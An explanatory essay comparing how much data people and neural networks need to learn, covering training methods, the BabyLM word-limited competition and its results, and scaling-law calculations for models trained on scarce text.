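# Human learning and neural network learning compared: data efficiency, generalisation and the analogy with brains

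## What is compared when people and networks learn

Comparisons of human and machine learning usually find that a neural network needs far more data to acquire a skill than a person needs experience to acquire a similar one. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies that build self-driving cars collect many millions of miles of driving. By adulthood a person has heard and read a few hundred million words, while developers train the largest language models (networks that produce text) on tens of trillions. Some researchers conclude that current AI lacks something basic. Others think the comparison is unfair, since the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move. Some writers argue instead from anatomy, inferring from certain resemblances between artificial networks and brains that the networks have an ability that brains have.

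### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a formula that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". The adjustable numbers in the formula are called parameters. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had about 60 million parameters. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) puts the largest current language models at roughly five trillion.

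Before training, the parameters usually hold random values and the outputs are useless. Training means running an example through the network, measuring how far the output is from the right answer (the prediction error), and changing the parameters to shrink the error. A toy network might have one parameter, w, which multiplies the input. If the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is −16, so the error falls as w rises. Gradient descent moves the parameter a small step against the slope. If the step is a tenth of the slope, w becomes 2.6, the output becomes 5.2 and the squared error falls to 0.64.

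A real network passes its input through many layers, so a parameter in an early layer affects the error only through the layers after it. Backpropagation calculates the slope of the error with respect to every parameter in one backward sweep. It starts from the error at the output and works back layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus.

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses broad data. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a unit of text that is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The error is large when the actual next token had a low probability. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained parameters on a narrower task, such as answering legal questions. In reinforcement learning, the network produces attempts, and training adjusts it according to the reward each attempt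 earns. Patel describes this as a way of manufacturing data, in which developers use computing power to generate many attempts at a problem, an automatic checker picks out the good ones, and training makes those more probable. This works only if the network sometimes succeeds, which Patel gives as the reason AI companies also pay experts in every field for worked examples. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements come increasingly from the stages after pretraining.

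In-context learning does not change the model's parameters. If a user puts a few words of an invented language and their plurals into the input, the model forms the plural of the next word by the same rule. Once the examples are out of the input, the model can no longer apply the rule.

### Data efficiency and its four conditions

Data efficiency, which many papers call "sample efficiency", is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance on a given task. The quantity to compare is D(T, p, s), the amount of data a learner in starting state s needs to perform task T at level p. The starting state includes the learner's prior, meaning everything it brings to the task through inheritance, design or earlier learning. Patel asks how much data a learner needs in a domain to "operate fluently and competently". This is a sensible everyday definition, but it doesn't specify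 p or s.

An invented example shows how much depends on s. The task is to tell two species of mushroom apart in photographs, and the level is 90 per cent correct on new photographs.

| Learner | Starting state | Labelled photographs needed |
|---|---|---|
| An adult | Ordinary eyesight, no interest in mushrooms | 20 |
| A network | Random parameters | 5,000 |
| The same network | Pretrained on ten million photographs of other things | 8 |

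The randomly initialised network needs 250 times as many photographs as the adult, while the adult needs 2.5 times as many as the pretrained network. The two networks differ only in their starting state. If the ten million photographs used in pretraining are counted, the pretrained network's total rises to 10,000,008. But the adult's total would then have to include every waking hour since birth, and there is no agreed way to convert those hours into photographs.

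Changing the other conditions can undermine the comparison as much. If the level is 99.9 per cent, the adult may never reach it, in which case D is infinite and there is no ratio to report. If the task is predicting the next token, which is what pretraining rewards, rather than conversation, the person does worse than the model. Samuel Knoche notes in the LessWrong post *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) that language models were already better than people at this in 2022.

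The choice of unit matters most in reinforcement learning. Patel observes that a student works through a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. The ratio of model to human practice is therefore hundreds of times smaller if one counts problems rather than attempts. The result also depends on which people are compared with the model. The psychologist Frank (2023) estimated that the language models of the time were trained on up to 100,000 times as many words as children receive, and at least 1,000 times as many as the best-read adults.

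### Which machine process to set beside a person

Much of the disagreement about starting states arises because writers do not say which machine process they are treating as the equivalent of a person's learning.

If human learning is compared with pretraining, people seem to need astonishingly little data. Patel compares a whole childhood of language with a whole training corpus and finds that the corpus is close to a million times larger. This comparison treats a newborn as a network with random parameters, which is disputed.

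Fine-tuning seems a closer match than pretraining for an adult learning a new skill. People rarely start from nothing. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023) gives the example of programmers, who learn a new language faster if they already know a few. This comparison excludes both the trillions of tokens used in pretraining and the person's childhood. Patel thinks a large gap remains, because an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a programming language, yet AI companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples for models that have already finished pretraining. This is suggestive, but it is evidence about what companies buy, and a company with money to spend has little reason to find out the smallest amount of data that would be enough.

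The gap in data efficiency can vanish when human learning is compared with in-context learning. Knoche points to models that pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example, or use a programming library correctly after reading its documentation once, while many programmers need longer.

Some experiments suggest that human learning fits more than one of these categories. When a simple rule sorts items into two groups, people learn better if they see all of one group and then all of the other. When there is no simple rule, they learn better from a shuffled mixture. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (a different Frank, at Brown University) reproduced both patterns in a single network in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (2024). Their 64 items had two features with eight possible values each, and the network received 32 of the items with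 labels. A single feature determined the group in one version of the task, while in the other both features did and no simple rule worked.

A network with random parameters could learn only by changing those parameters. It always did better with shuffled examples than with blocks, where it saw one group at a time, because training on the second group overwrote what it had learned about the first. The researchers also tested a network that had already practised on many related sorting tasks. With its parameters frozen, it could solve new rule-based tasks from the 32 examples in its input, which is called in-context learning, and it did better with blocks. Where no short rule existed, in-context learning failed, the errors drove changes to the parameters, and the network again did better with shuffled examples.

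The network's results match people's well, but partly because of how Russin and colleagues trained it. They had filled its earlier training with rule-based tasks in blocks, which produced the advantage for blocks. The experiment therefore shows that one network can learn in both ways, but not how brains came to do so.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that in-context learning is not a suitable stand-in for human learning over months and years. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he reserves "real" continual learning for lasting changes to the parameters that build new concepts on top of earlier new concepts. He imagines a language model whose training data contain no linear algebra, which is given linear algebra textbooks in its input and asked questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, because it computes each token in one pass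 through a fixed number of layers. Eigenvectors presuppose matrix multiplication, which presupposes matrices, and working through such a subject takes more sequential steps than one pass allows. A human student would be able to answer the questions after some weeks, because her brain would change as she read.

A commenter on the post replied that a model can write explanations to itself and read them back in, and that this removes the limit on steps. Byrnes answered that such notes only add more textbook material. Nobody had run the experiment when he wrote, so both views are predictions.

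Even two machine processes are hard to compare fairly. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier studies that fine-tuned small models but tested in-context learning on larger ones, and studies whose test material may have appeared in the pretraining data. Its experiments use artificial formal languages to avoid the second problem.

### Arguing from likeness to a brain

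Other comparisons leave data aside and infer an ability from a resemblance. Spelled out, such an argument from analogy has three premises:

1. The network resembles a brain in respect R.
2. R is what gives the brain ability C.
3. Nothing else needed for C is missing from the network.

If all of these hold, the network has C. In practice people often state the resemblance and leave the rest to the reader.

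The premises resemble three requirements that the philosopher Mary Hesse set for scientific analogies in 1966. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains, Hesse required observable similarities, a causal link between the shared features and the inferred one, and no known essential difference. The last requirement is weaker than saying that nothing is missing, because someone who knows very little about brains will know of few essential differences and so will easily pass Hesse's test.

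A longer list of similarities cannot make up for an unknown cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Thomas Reid, who in 1785 noted that other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that some have moons. He found it "not unreasonable" to think them inhabited. John Stuart Mill thought the argument weak because so much about the planets was unknown. The entry also compares swans with line segments. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments, but no one expects congruent line segments to gather in groups because swans of one colour do.

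Brains and artificial networks both contain many simple units whose connections change with experience. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes how the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes gradually, more as an artificial network does. Language models have no counterpart to the hippocampus. If remembering a fact after hearing it once depends on the hippocampus, then the resemblance between networks and the neocortex is real but does not show that language models have this ability.

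The lack of a counterpart to some part of the brain proves that a network lacks the matching ability only if nothing else could do that part's job. Something else might do it, at least for a while. Russin and colleagues, for example, liken in-context learning to working memory, which neuroscientists associate with the prefrontal cortex.

### Three readings of the gap

Patel holds that people are on a different scaling curve from current models. A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's error to its size and its training data, and the one he uses, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 in their work on a model named Chinchilla, has this form:

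$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the error, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the lower limit on the error. The size term and the data term are added together. With the published exponents (α = 0.34, β = 0.28), a model that divides its compute optimally has a size term 0.82 times as large as its data term. If the model were infinitely large, the size term would disappear. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the error, so the model would need less data by a factor of 1.82 to the power 1/0.28, or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten. He estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than the models, so extra size cannot close the gap.

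The arithmetic is correct, but it describes prediction error during pretraining for one family of networks and has little bearing on how fast a finished model learns a new task.

Patel also rejects the reply that evolution did our pretraining. He writes that the genome is about three gigabytes, while a large model's parameters take up terabytes. (At two bits per letter, the genome is nearer three-quarters of a gigabyte, which strengthens his argument.) We therefore can't inherit all of a brain's finished connections, but we could inherit a more compact prior. Patel accepts this, and suspects that evolution found good settings and goals for learning.

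Knoche holds that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. These set people with years of experience against networks with random parameters, children who see and touch things against models that receive only text, and brains against networks small enough to fit in a car. Knoche adds that the brain has more connections than any current model has parameters, and that bigger models need less data. Patel's calculation challenges this last point, since the same formula caps the benefit of size at roughly tenfold. Knoche expects familiar methods to close most of any remaining gap, including world models (learned models that predict what an action will lead to) and better ways of learning after deployment. Most of these methods save data by using more computing power.

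In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that a much more powerful kind of learning algorithm has yet to be discovered, and that language models are the wrong kind. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Humans invented farming and computers with the same brain design, specified by a small genome, and a person can learn to pilot an unfamiliar robot within hours. Researchers have dozens of incompatible theories of what the cortex's layers do, and none has produced a simulation that does what a cortex does.

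The cortex is proof that some such algorithm exists. It does not settle whether the algorithm is simple or whether language models could reach the same abilities another way, and Byrnes says he does not argue the second point there. He and Knoche also disagree less about the data than their conclusions suggest. Replying to Knoche, Byrnes agreed that comparing a teenager's thirty hours of practice with a self-driving company's training data is "apples-and-oranges", because the teenager also has life experience. Knoche grants that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, but he expects them to resemble existing ones and to need more computing power, whereas Byrnes expects a new kind of algorithm that needs far less.

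## A child's words and a language model's training text

Language is the easiest skill to compare by amount of data, because people and language models both take in words. But published estimates of how many times more words a model takes in than a person range from about a thousand to nearly a million, mostly because writers compare different people and different models.

### Counting the words

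In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. For someone awake 16 hours a day, that comes to 11.7 million words a year and 210 million by the age of 18, close to Patel's figure of 200 million.

Recordings of young children point to a lower rate. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) for a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, or roughly 340 to 1,200 per waking hour, including speech the child overhears. At that rate, a child has heard 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which Warstadt and colleagues round up to 100 million.

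Reading accounts for part of the difference. Frank adds about ten million words a year for a young person who reads two or three books a week, which is a generous assumption. His totals for a 20-year-old range from 30 million words, for someone who heard little speech growing up and with nothing added for reading, to 400 million for a keen reader.

Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout (2025) on about 40 trillion. Alibaba trained Qwen3 (2025) on 36 trillion. Many companies keep their figures secret, but Patel estimates that the leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions. The table shows four corpus sizes divided by four estimates of a person's words.

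| Person | Words | GPT-3 (2020), 0.5 trillion tokens | Llama 3, 15 trillion | Llama 4 Scout, 40 trillion | High estimate for 2026, 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old, little language | 30 million | 17,000 | 500,000 | 1.3 million | 6.7 million |
| 12-year-old, rounded up | 100 million | 5,000 | 150,000 | 400,000 | 2 million |
| 18-year-old, Patel's rate | 200 million | 2,500 | 75,000 | 200,000 | 1 million |
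| 20-year-old, keen reader | 400 million | 1,250 | 37,500 | 100,000 | 500,000 |

The ratio of a model's training text to the words a person has encountered is near a thousand only if the model is old and the person reads a lot. Patel's "close to a million fold" requires a corpus of nearly 200 trillion tokens. With ten trillion, the bottom of his range, the same method gives 50,000. Counting the model's text in words instead of tokens would lower every ratio by about a quarter. For most people, a reasonable ratio is between 40,000 and 400,000 when the comparison is with recent models whose makers have published a figure.

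Some published ratios don't match the figures they are based on. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes training sets of more than a trillion words as 1,000 times what an average 13-year-old has experienced, which implies that the child has met a billion words. If the child has met 100 million, the ratio is 10,000. According to Neuroscience News' *Why Children Learn Language Faster Than AI*, a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At Patel's rate, a person would take in about 1.1 trillion words in that time, so the figure fits the models of 2022 better than those of 2026.

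People who build the models also see a gap. *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, published by The Transcript Desk, is a conversation with Jeff Dean and three other leaders of Google's Gemini project. Its chapter list includes the need for "far better data-efficient learning" under what is still disappointing.

These ratios compare how much data the child and the model received, not how much each needed. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens cover 119 languages and dialects as well as computer code, and Alibaba did not base that total on what learning English grammar requires. The child and the model also learned to do different things.

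### A competition with a word limit

The BabyLM challenge, which university and industry researchers have run every year since 2023, limits the amount of training data and measures performance. Teams train a language model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track or 10 million in Strict-Small. The smaller limit is roughly the number of words a child hears in the first two to five years of life.

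The organisers supply a corpus of children's stories, everyday dialogue, film subtitles, simplified Wikipedia articles and transcripts of adults talking with children. Those transcripts made up only 5 per cent of the text in 2023 and have made up about 29 per cent since 2024. Teams have also been free to assemble their own corpora since 2024. The supplied corpus only approximates what a child hears. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, report that it contained more toxic and hateful sentences than the training corpus of BERT, Google's 2018 language model. They released a cleaned version for the 2026 round.

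At first the limit applied only to the size of the corpus, so a model could read the same text any number of times. The 2023 winner went through the larger corpus more than 450 times and the smaller one more than 2,000 times, for a total exposure of about 45 billion and 20 billion words respectively. The larger total is over a hundred times the number of words Frank's keen reader has met by the age of 20. The description "trained on 100 million words" leaves out these repeated readings, so it is not comparable to a count of the words a child has met.

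Since 2025 the BabyLM Challenge has capped training at 1 billion words, counting repeats, in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small, or about ten readings of the full corpus in each. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025), Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues justify the cap by arguing that dozens or hundreds of repetitions are implausible for a child, and that unlimited repetition favours teams with more computers. The cap seems to have reduced that advantage. In 2024 the entries that used more compute scored higher, but in 2025 they did so in only one of the four tracks.

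The best-known test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. A second set of tests, (Super)GLUE, requires the model to make judgements such as whether one sentence follows from another or whether two sentences mean the same. The organisers first fine-tune each model on examples of these tasks, so the scores measure how useful the pretraining was rather than what the model could do straight after it.

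### What won and what helped

ELC-BERT, which won the BabyLM Challenge in 2023, changed the standard architecture by giving each layer a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers. Trained on 100 million words, it scored 85 per cent on BLiMP, while Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 84. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, combined two training objectives, predicting the next token and filling in hidden ones. Mueller, Ross and colleagues report in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) that it scored 86.1 on BLiMP, within 2.5 points of human judges.

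The 2025 round gave separate awards for accuracy and for human-likeness, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches people's. A diffusion model, which learns to restore texts with many words missing, won the 100-million-word award for accuracy. The 10-million-word award for accuracy went to a model trained by hiding the words it predicted least accurately. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, won the 10-million-word award for human-likeness.

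At 100 million words, however, neither winner beat GPT-BERT, a baseline that the organisers retrained under the new cap. Its best version averaged 43.5 across accuracy and human-likeness, while the winners averaged 36.6 and 35.5. At 10 million words, the mixture-of-experts model scored 42.3 and the best baseline 37.4. The cap made progress in the larger track harder than earlier rising scores had suggested.

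In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams tried a curriculum instead, giving the model easy text before hard text. They sorted sentences by length, word rarity or syntactic complexity, or enlarged the vocabulary step by step. Most found no consistent gain, and neither did a team that systematically compared the main kinds of curriculum.

Mueller and colleagues used a regression to find which choices went with higher scores among the 2024 entries. Scores were 4.5 points higher with new training objectives, 4.8 with newly built datasets and 3.5 with changes to the architecture. Entries that used curricula scored 3.6 points lower than other approaches, a difference just short of statistical significance. Teams chose their own methods, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but in 2025 curricula were again the most popular approach and changes to the objective or architecture again did best. If simple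 sentences help children because they come first, these networks don't benefit in the same way.

Models trained on this little text have largely lacked in-context learning. In 2023 the organisers tried to test models this way, and their baselines often did no better than guessing. In 2025 they again considered testing without fine-tuning and concluded that in-context learning does not emerge robustly from so little data. Charpentier and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues (2022), who found that induction heads, circuits linked to in-context learning, develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it there.

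This weakens Knoche's argument that the gap can vanish when human learning is compared with in-context learning. The comparison is fair for a finished model, but to acquire the ability to learn from one example, the model needed several times more text than a well-read 20-year-old has encountered. Frank notes that even a child who hears very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

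### What ten million words teach

The public leaderboard for 2026 shows which abilities models can learn from little text. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recorded the Strict-Small scores on 8 September, before the autumn workshop. The top entry, which scored 42.25 overall, was their own, and an AI system called Qiushi Engine did the research for it autonomously. The last column covers this entry, the team's previous model and the eight best entries from other publishers.

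| Test | What it measures | Score from guessing | Top entry | Range of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Preferring the grammatical sentence | 50 | 68.27 | 67.13 to 73.11 |
| BLiMP supplement | The same for questions and dialogue | 50 | 63.28 | 56.01 to 66.52 |
| EWoK | Basic world knowledge in context | 50 | 49.82 | 49.82 to 56.07 |
| Entity tracking | Where an object is after several moves | 20 | 29.40 | 16.59 to 29.40 |
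| COMPS | Giving a new concept the properties of its category | 50 | 52.16 | 52.05 to 55.43 |
| GlobalPIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 37.5 | 40.05 | 36.08 to 40.68 |
| (Super)GLUE | Understanding sentences, after fine-tuning | Varies | 69.05 | 65.29 to 70.44 |
| Reading | Explaining how long people take over words | 0 | 8.20 | 1.84 to 8.20 |
| Age of acquisition | Learning words in the order children do | 0 | 0.00 | −15.10 to 0.00 |

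The overall score is the plain average of nine numbers on different scales, so 42.25 cannot be read as the percentage of English the model knows, and the individual rows are more informative. On BLiMP, every entry scores at least 17 points above guessing. On physical common sense, the best entry is only about 3 points above guessing, and on entity tracking, four of the ten score below random guessing among the five answers.

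Training on more text improves a model's world knowledge only a little. In 2024, GPT-BERT scored 54.6 on EWoK when trained on 10 million words and 58.4 when trained on 100 million, the highest score of that year. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the corpus may not contain the knowledge EWoK tests, or that current architectures learn grammar more easily than facts about objects.

Yang and colleagues argue that nearby words are usually enough to predict the next word, so training puts little pressure on a model to use earlier text and update what it has read. This would apply to entity tracking. Suppose a passage says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, and a question follows about where the key is. A model that has merely linked "key" with "drawer" could answer wrongly, but it will still predict most ordinary sentences well.

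The 2026 grammar scores are also lower than older ones. In 2024, GPT-BERT scored 81.2 on BLiMP with a training corpus of the same size, 10 million words, but no cap on repetition. No entry in the table exceeds 73.11. Training data and other details also changed, so the cap may not explain the whole drop. The drop is still a good reason to check how many times any model was trained on its "child-sized" corpus.

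### Why a child might need fewer words

Frank proposes three compatible explanations: evolution gave children a useful prior, their senses tie words to things, and other people talk with them rather than just near them. He adds that some of the gap may come from unequal tests, since researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help and language models hard ones.

BabyLM provides little evidence about the first explanation. Teams that built assumptions from linguistics into their 2024 models scored 7.3 points lower than others, which suggests that those particular assumptions don't help. But sorting sentences by grammatical complexity does not give a model "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, which is one kind of prior Frank describes. As for the senses, no entry that added images to text has beaten the organisers' image-and-text baselines.

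The organisers added an interaction track in 2025, which tested the social explanation more directly. A small student model could write text and receive feedback from a larger teacher model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The student's input, including text from the teacher, was limited to 100 million words, and its own output to another 100 million. The student had no access to the teacher's parameters or probabilities. In the winning entry, the student completed stories, the teacher graded them for coherence, readability and creativity, and the grades served as the reward in reinforcement learning.

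One interactive entry averaged 37.6, well below the 43.5 of GPT-BERT, which was trained on text without interaction. No interactive entry outperformed the models in the Strict track, and Choshen and colleagues give this as one reason for closing the interactive track in 2026. Teams may still use teachers in the other tracks.

GPT-BERT also had a better architecture than many interactive models, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of interaction. The organisers' baselines give a cleaner comparison because both used the same network design, GPT-2 Small. One was trained on text alone and the other with a teacher that corrected its unfinished passages. With the teacher, the average score rose from 36.2 to 37.3. All of the gain was in human-likeness, which rose from 17.1 to 20.4, while accuracy fell slightly from 55.4 to 54.1. The effect is small and comes from one pair of models, but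 the social explanation would predict a gain in human-likeness.

A teacher model is also a poor substitute for a parent. It corrects written stories, so teacher and learner have no shared scene in which to point at things. It also brings in outside knowledge, because the word limit covers the text it writes but not the trillions of tokens it was trained on. A good result would therefore have been hard to credit to conversation alone, and the weak result is little evidence that conversation doesn't help.

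Parents often tell children the same thing several times in different words ("Put it in the box. In the box, put it in"). Haga and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write such rephrasings for sentences from real transcripts and found that changing their share of the training text could improve scores, though the effect had no simple relation to the amount. The 2026 leaderboard leaders used a related method, pairing passages with shorter restatements and using the words saved to include more pairs. Yang and colleagues found that models trained on restated passages learned to use context differently from models trained on exact repeats, and that whether restating helped depended on the task.

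Salhan and colleagues (2025) worked on turn-taking instead. They trained small models further on telephone conversations and a teacher's demonstrations, so that each reply would follow from what the other party had just written. The replies became more grammatical and cohesive, so small models can get better at dialogue. Frank's explanation depends on whether dialogue also lets them learn the rest of the language from fewer words, which these results do not show.

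Caroline Rowland and colleagues offer the strongest version of the social account in their 2025 framework for language acquisition, which the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics describes in *Brains over Bots*. In their view, children create their own opportunities to learn by crawling, pointing and engaging with the people around them, so the words they hear tend to concern what they are already attending to. The framework organises existing findings but does not measure how much this reduces the number of words a child needs to hear. No BabyLM track has yet tested it, because none of the models selected the topics of its training text.

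### What a model that passes grammar tests shows about children

Some linguists have long argued that children hear too little language to learn its grammar unless some of that knowledge is innate. GPT-BERT has no grammar built in, yet after training on 100 million words it agrees with English speakers on most BLiMP pairs. So at least for these constructions, that much text contains enough evidence for a general-purpose learner to learn them.

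Warstadt and colleagues do not think the model has picked up a shortcut that happens to fit BLiMP, because the test imitates the sentence pairs linguists use to study people. They also ran a test designed to detect shortcuts. In one version, a model learns to sort sentences into two groups. Sentences in the first group all contain both an adjective and the word "the", and sentences in the second contain neither. The model then has to classify "A big dog barked", which has an adjective but no "the". On a scale from −1 (always follows the surface clue) to 1 (always follows the grammar), ELC-BERT scored 0.47 and Llama 2 scored 0.26. Earlier work had suggested that networks of this general kind need over a billion words of training text before they favour grammar over surface clues at all.

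A large gap remains between such a model and a child. By Frank's estimates, a five-year-old, who already speaks fluently, has heard between 6 and 60 million words, and heard them only once. The best BLiMP scores come from models trained on the larger corpus, read many times. Children also do much more with grammar than choose the better of two sentences, since they use it to say new things and be understood. When Askari and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models detect violations of conversational norms, models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

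The models also don't seem to learn words in the order children do. In the 2026 table, nine of the ten entries score zero on age of acquisition. The scoring program returns zero when it finds no reliable correlation with the order in which children learn words, so a zero does not mean that the model learned no words. The tenth has a negative score, meaning it tended to learn words early that children learn late. It also had the highest average of the ten on the seven language tasks.

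Small models are perhaps more useful to psychologists for running experiments than as models of how children learn. Wilcox (2025) points out that small datasets are easier to curate and control. A researcher could remove every passive sentence from a 10-million-word corpus, train a model on the rest and see whether it still accepts the passive, an experiment nobody could run on a child. If it did, children would not *need* to hear passives to learn them, but it would still take studies of children to find out whether they do learn them that way.

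## Training language models on limited text

BabyLM teams use little text because the rules limit it. Commercial developers have had no such limit, and collecting more text has usually been the cheapest way to improve a model. If they could have trained equally good models on less text by paying for more computing, some of the gap in data efficiency between people and language models may exist because extra text was cheaper than extra computing.

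*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that running costs also lead developers to train smaller models on more text than would make training itself cheapest, because a small model costs less each time someone uses it. That may change as text runs short. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3 per cent while the computing used for pretraining quadruples.

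### An infinitely large model

Patel's argument that size cannot close the gap rests on the Chinchilla law, for a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

An error of 3 means the model typically gave a probability of about 5 per cent to the token that came next. The lower limit E is above zero because nobody can always predict which word a writer will choose. A and B set the scale of the size and data terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast those terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. With α = 0.34, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by 21 per cent, and with β = 0.28, doubling the text cuts the data term by 18 per cent.

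Training takes roughly 6ND floating-point operations. On a fixed budget, 1 per cent more parameters therefore means about 1 per cent less text. At the best split this swap makes no difference to the error, so what the size term loses must equal what the data term gains:

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The size term is thus β/α times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term, so it can reach the same error with a smaller amount of text, D′:

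$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{D'}{D} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{-1/\beta}$$

E, A and B cancel, so the saving depends only on the two exponents. The published exponents give an 8.5-fold saving, which Patel rounds up to ten. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the constants from data in the original paper's charts and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which make the saving about 7-fold.

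But the calculation only applies to a model that starts at the best split between size and data, and many models are far from it. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, while Kim and colleagues report that models meant to need little compute to run are now trained on up to 2,000. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. For that model, the original constants give a size term of 0.17 and a data term of 0.08, so an infinitely large model could match it with 1/55 of the text. With the corrected constants, it would need about 1/165.

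These figures are rough, because Meta used different text from Hoffmann and colleagues, but they suggest that for small, heavily trained models, much more of the gap comes from saving on computing than Patel's calculation implies. A large gap would still remain, because dividing 15 trillion tokens by 165 leaves about 90 billion, some 900 times the 100 million words a 12-year-old has encountered.

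### Whether the law holds when text is scarce

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. An infinitely large model and a model trained on as few words as a child encounters are both far outside that range.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested Patel's assumption that model size and data contribute to the error separately. They trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million tokens. Cutting the text from 400 million tokens to 100 million added more error to the larger models, whereas it would have added the same error at every size if the contributions were separate. Xu and colleagues propose a formula in which the effects of size and data depend on each other, and it fits their results and those of Kim and colleagues better than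 the Chinchilla law does.

This is evidence against the Chinchilla law but not against Patel's conclusion. If scarce text hurts large models more than small ones, extra size helps less when text is scarce, so size is an even worse substitute for data than the original formula implies.

The law also doesn't account for repeated text. A developer who runs out of text can train on it again, and 2023 experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text. After that the benefit fades quickly. With enough passes the model overfits, meaning that it learns accidents of its training text, such as the exact wording of a sentence, and its predictions on new text get worse.

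Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, describe an extension of the law by Lovelace and colleagues that adds a penalty for overfitting:

$$P\,(R-1)^{\delta}\left(\frac{N}{U^{\gamma}}\right)^{\kappa}$$

R is the number of passes, U is the number of different tokens in the corpus, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The penalty is zero for one pass but grows with the number of parameters for more than one, so an infinitely large model trained on its text even twice would have an infinite error.

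That result is specific to one way of training. Lovelace and colleagues kept settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) the same for all models. Baron and colleagues reproduced this method on 100 million tokens. The error was lowest, at 3.35, with 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP of compute, and more compute made it worse. Baron's group then adjusted the settings to the model's size and the number of passes through the data, and averaged the predictions of several models. With these changes, the error fell below 3.20 at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.

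### Two hundred million tokens and unlimited computing

Kim and colleagues had already used both remedies in 2025 to test how good a model could get on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. They used 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as Patel thinks a person encounters by age 18.

They first tried what they call the standard recipe, repeating the text and enlarging the network, but both led to overfitting. Even with the best number of passes through the text for each size, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest error the recipe could reach was 3.75.

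The first remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the text repeatedly pushes it away from zero, so a chance pattern that appears once has less effect on the network. The best weight decay for the two largest networks was 3.2, about 30 times the 0.1 that developers usually use.

With this change, larger networks did better again, and the error followed a simple curve with N in billions of parameters:

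$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

The network with 1.4 billion parameters performed as well as a standard one trained on 2.09 times as much text. By this estimate, an infinitely large network would raise that only to 2.29 times. At this scale, Patel seems to be right that size alone soon stops helping.

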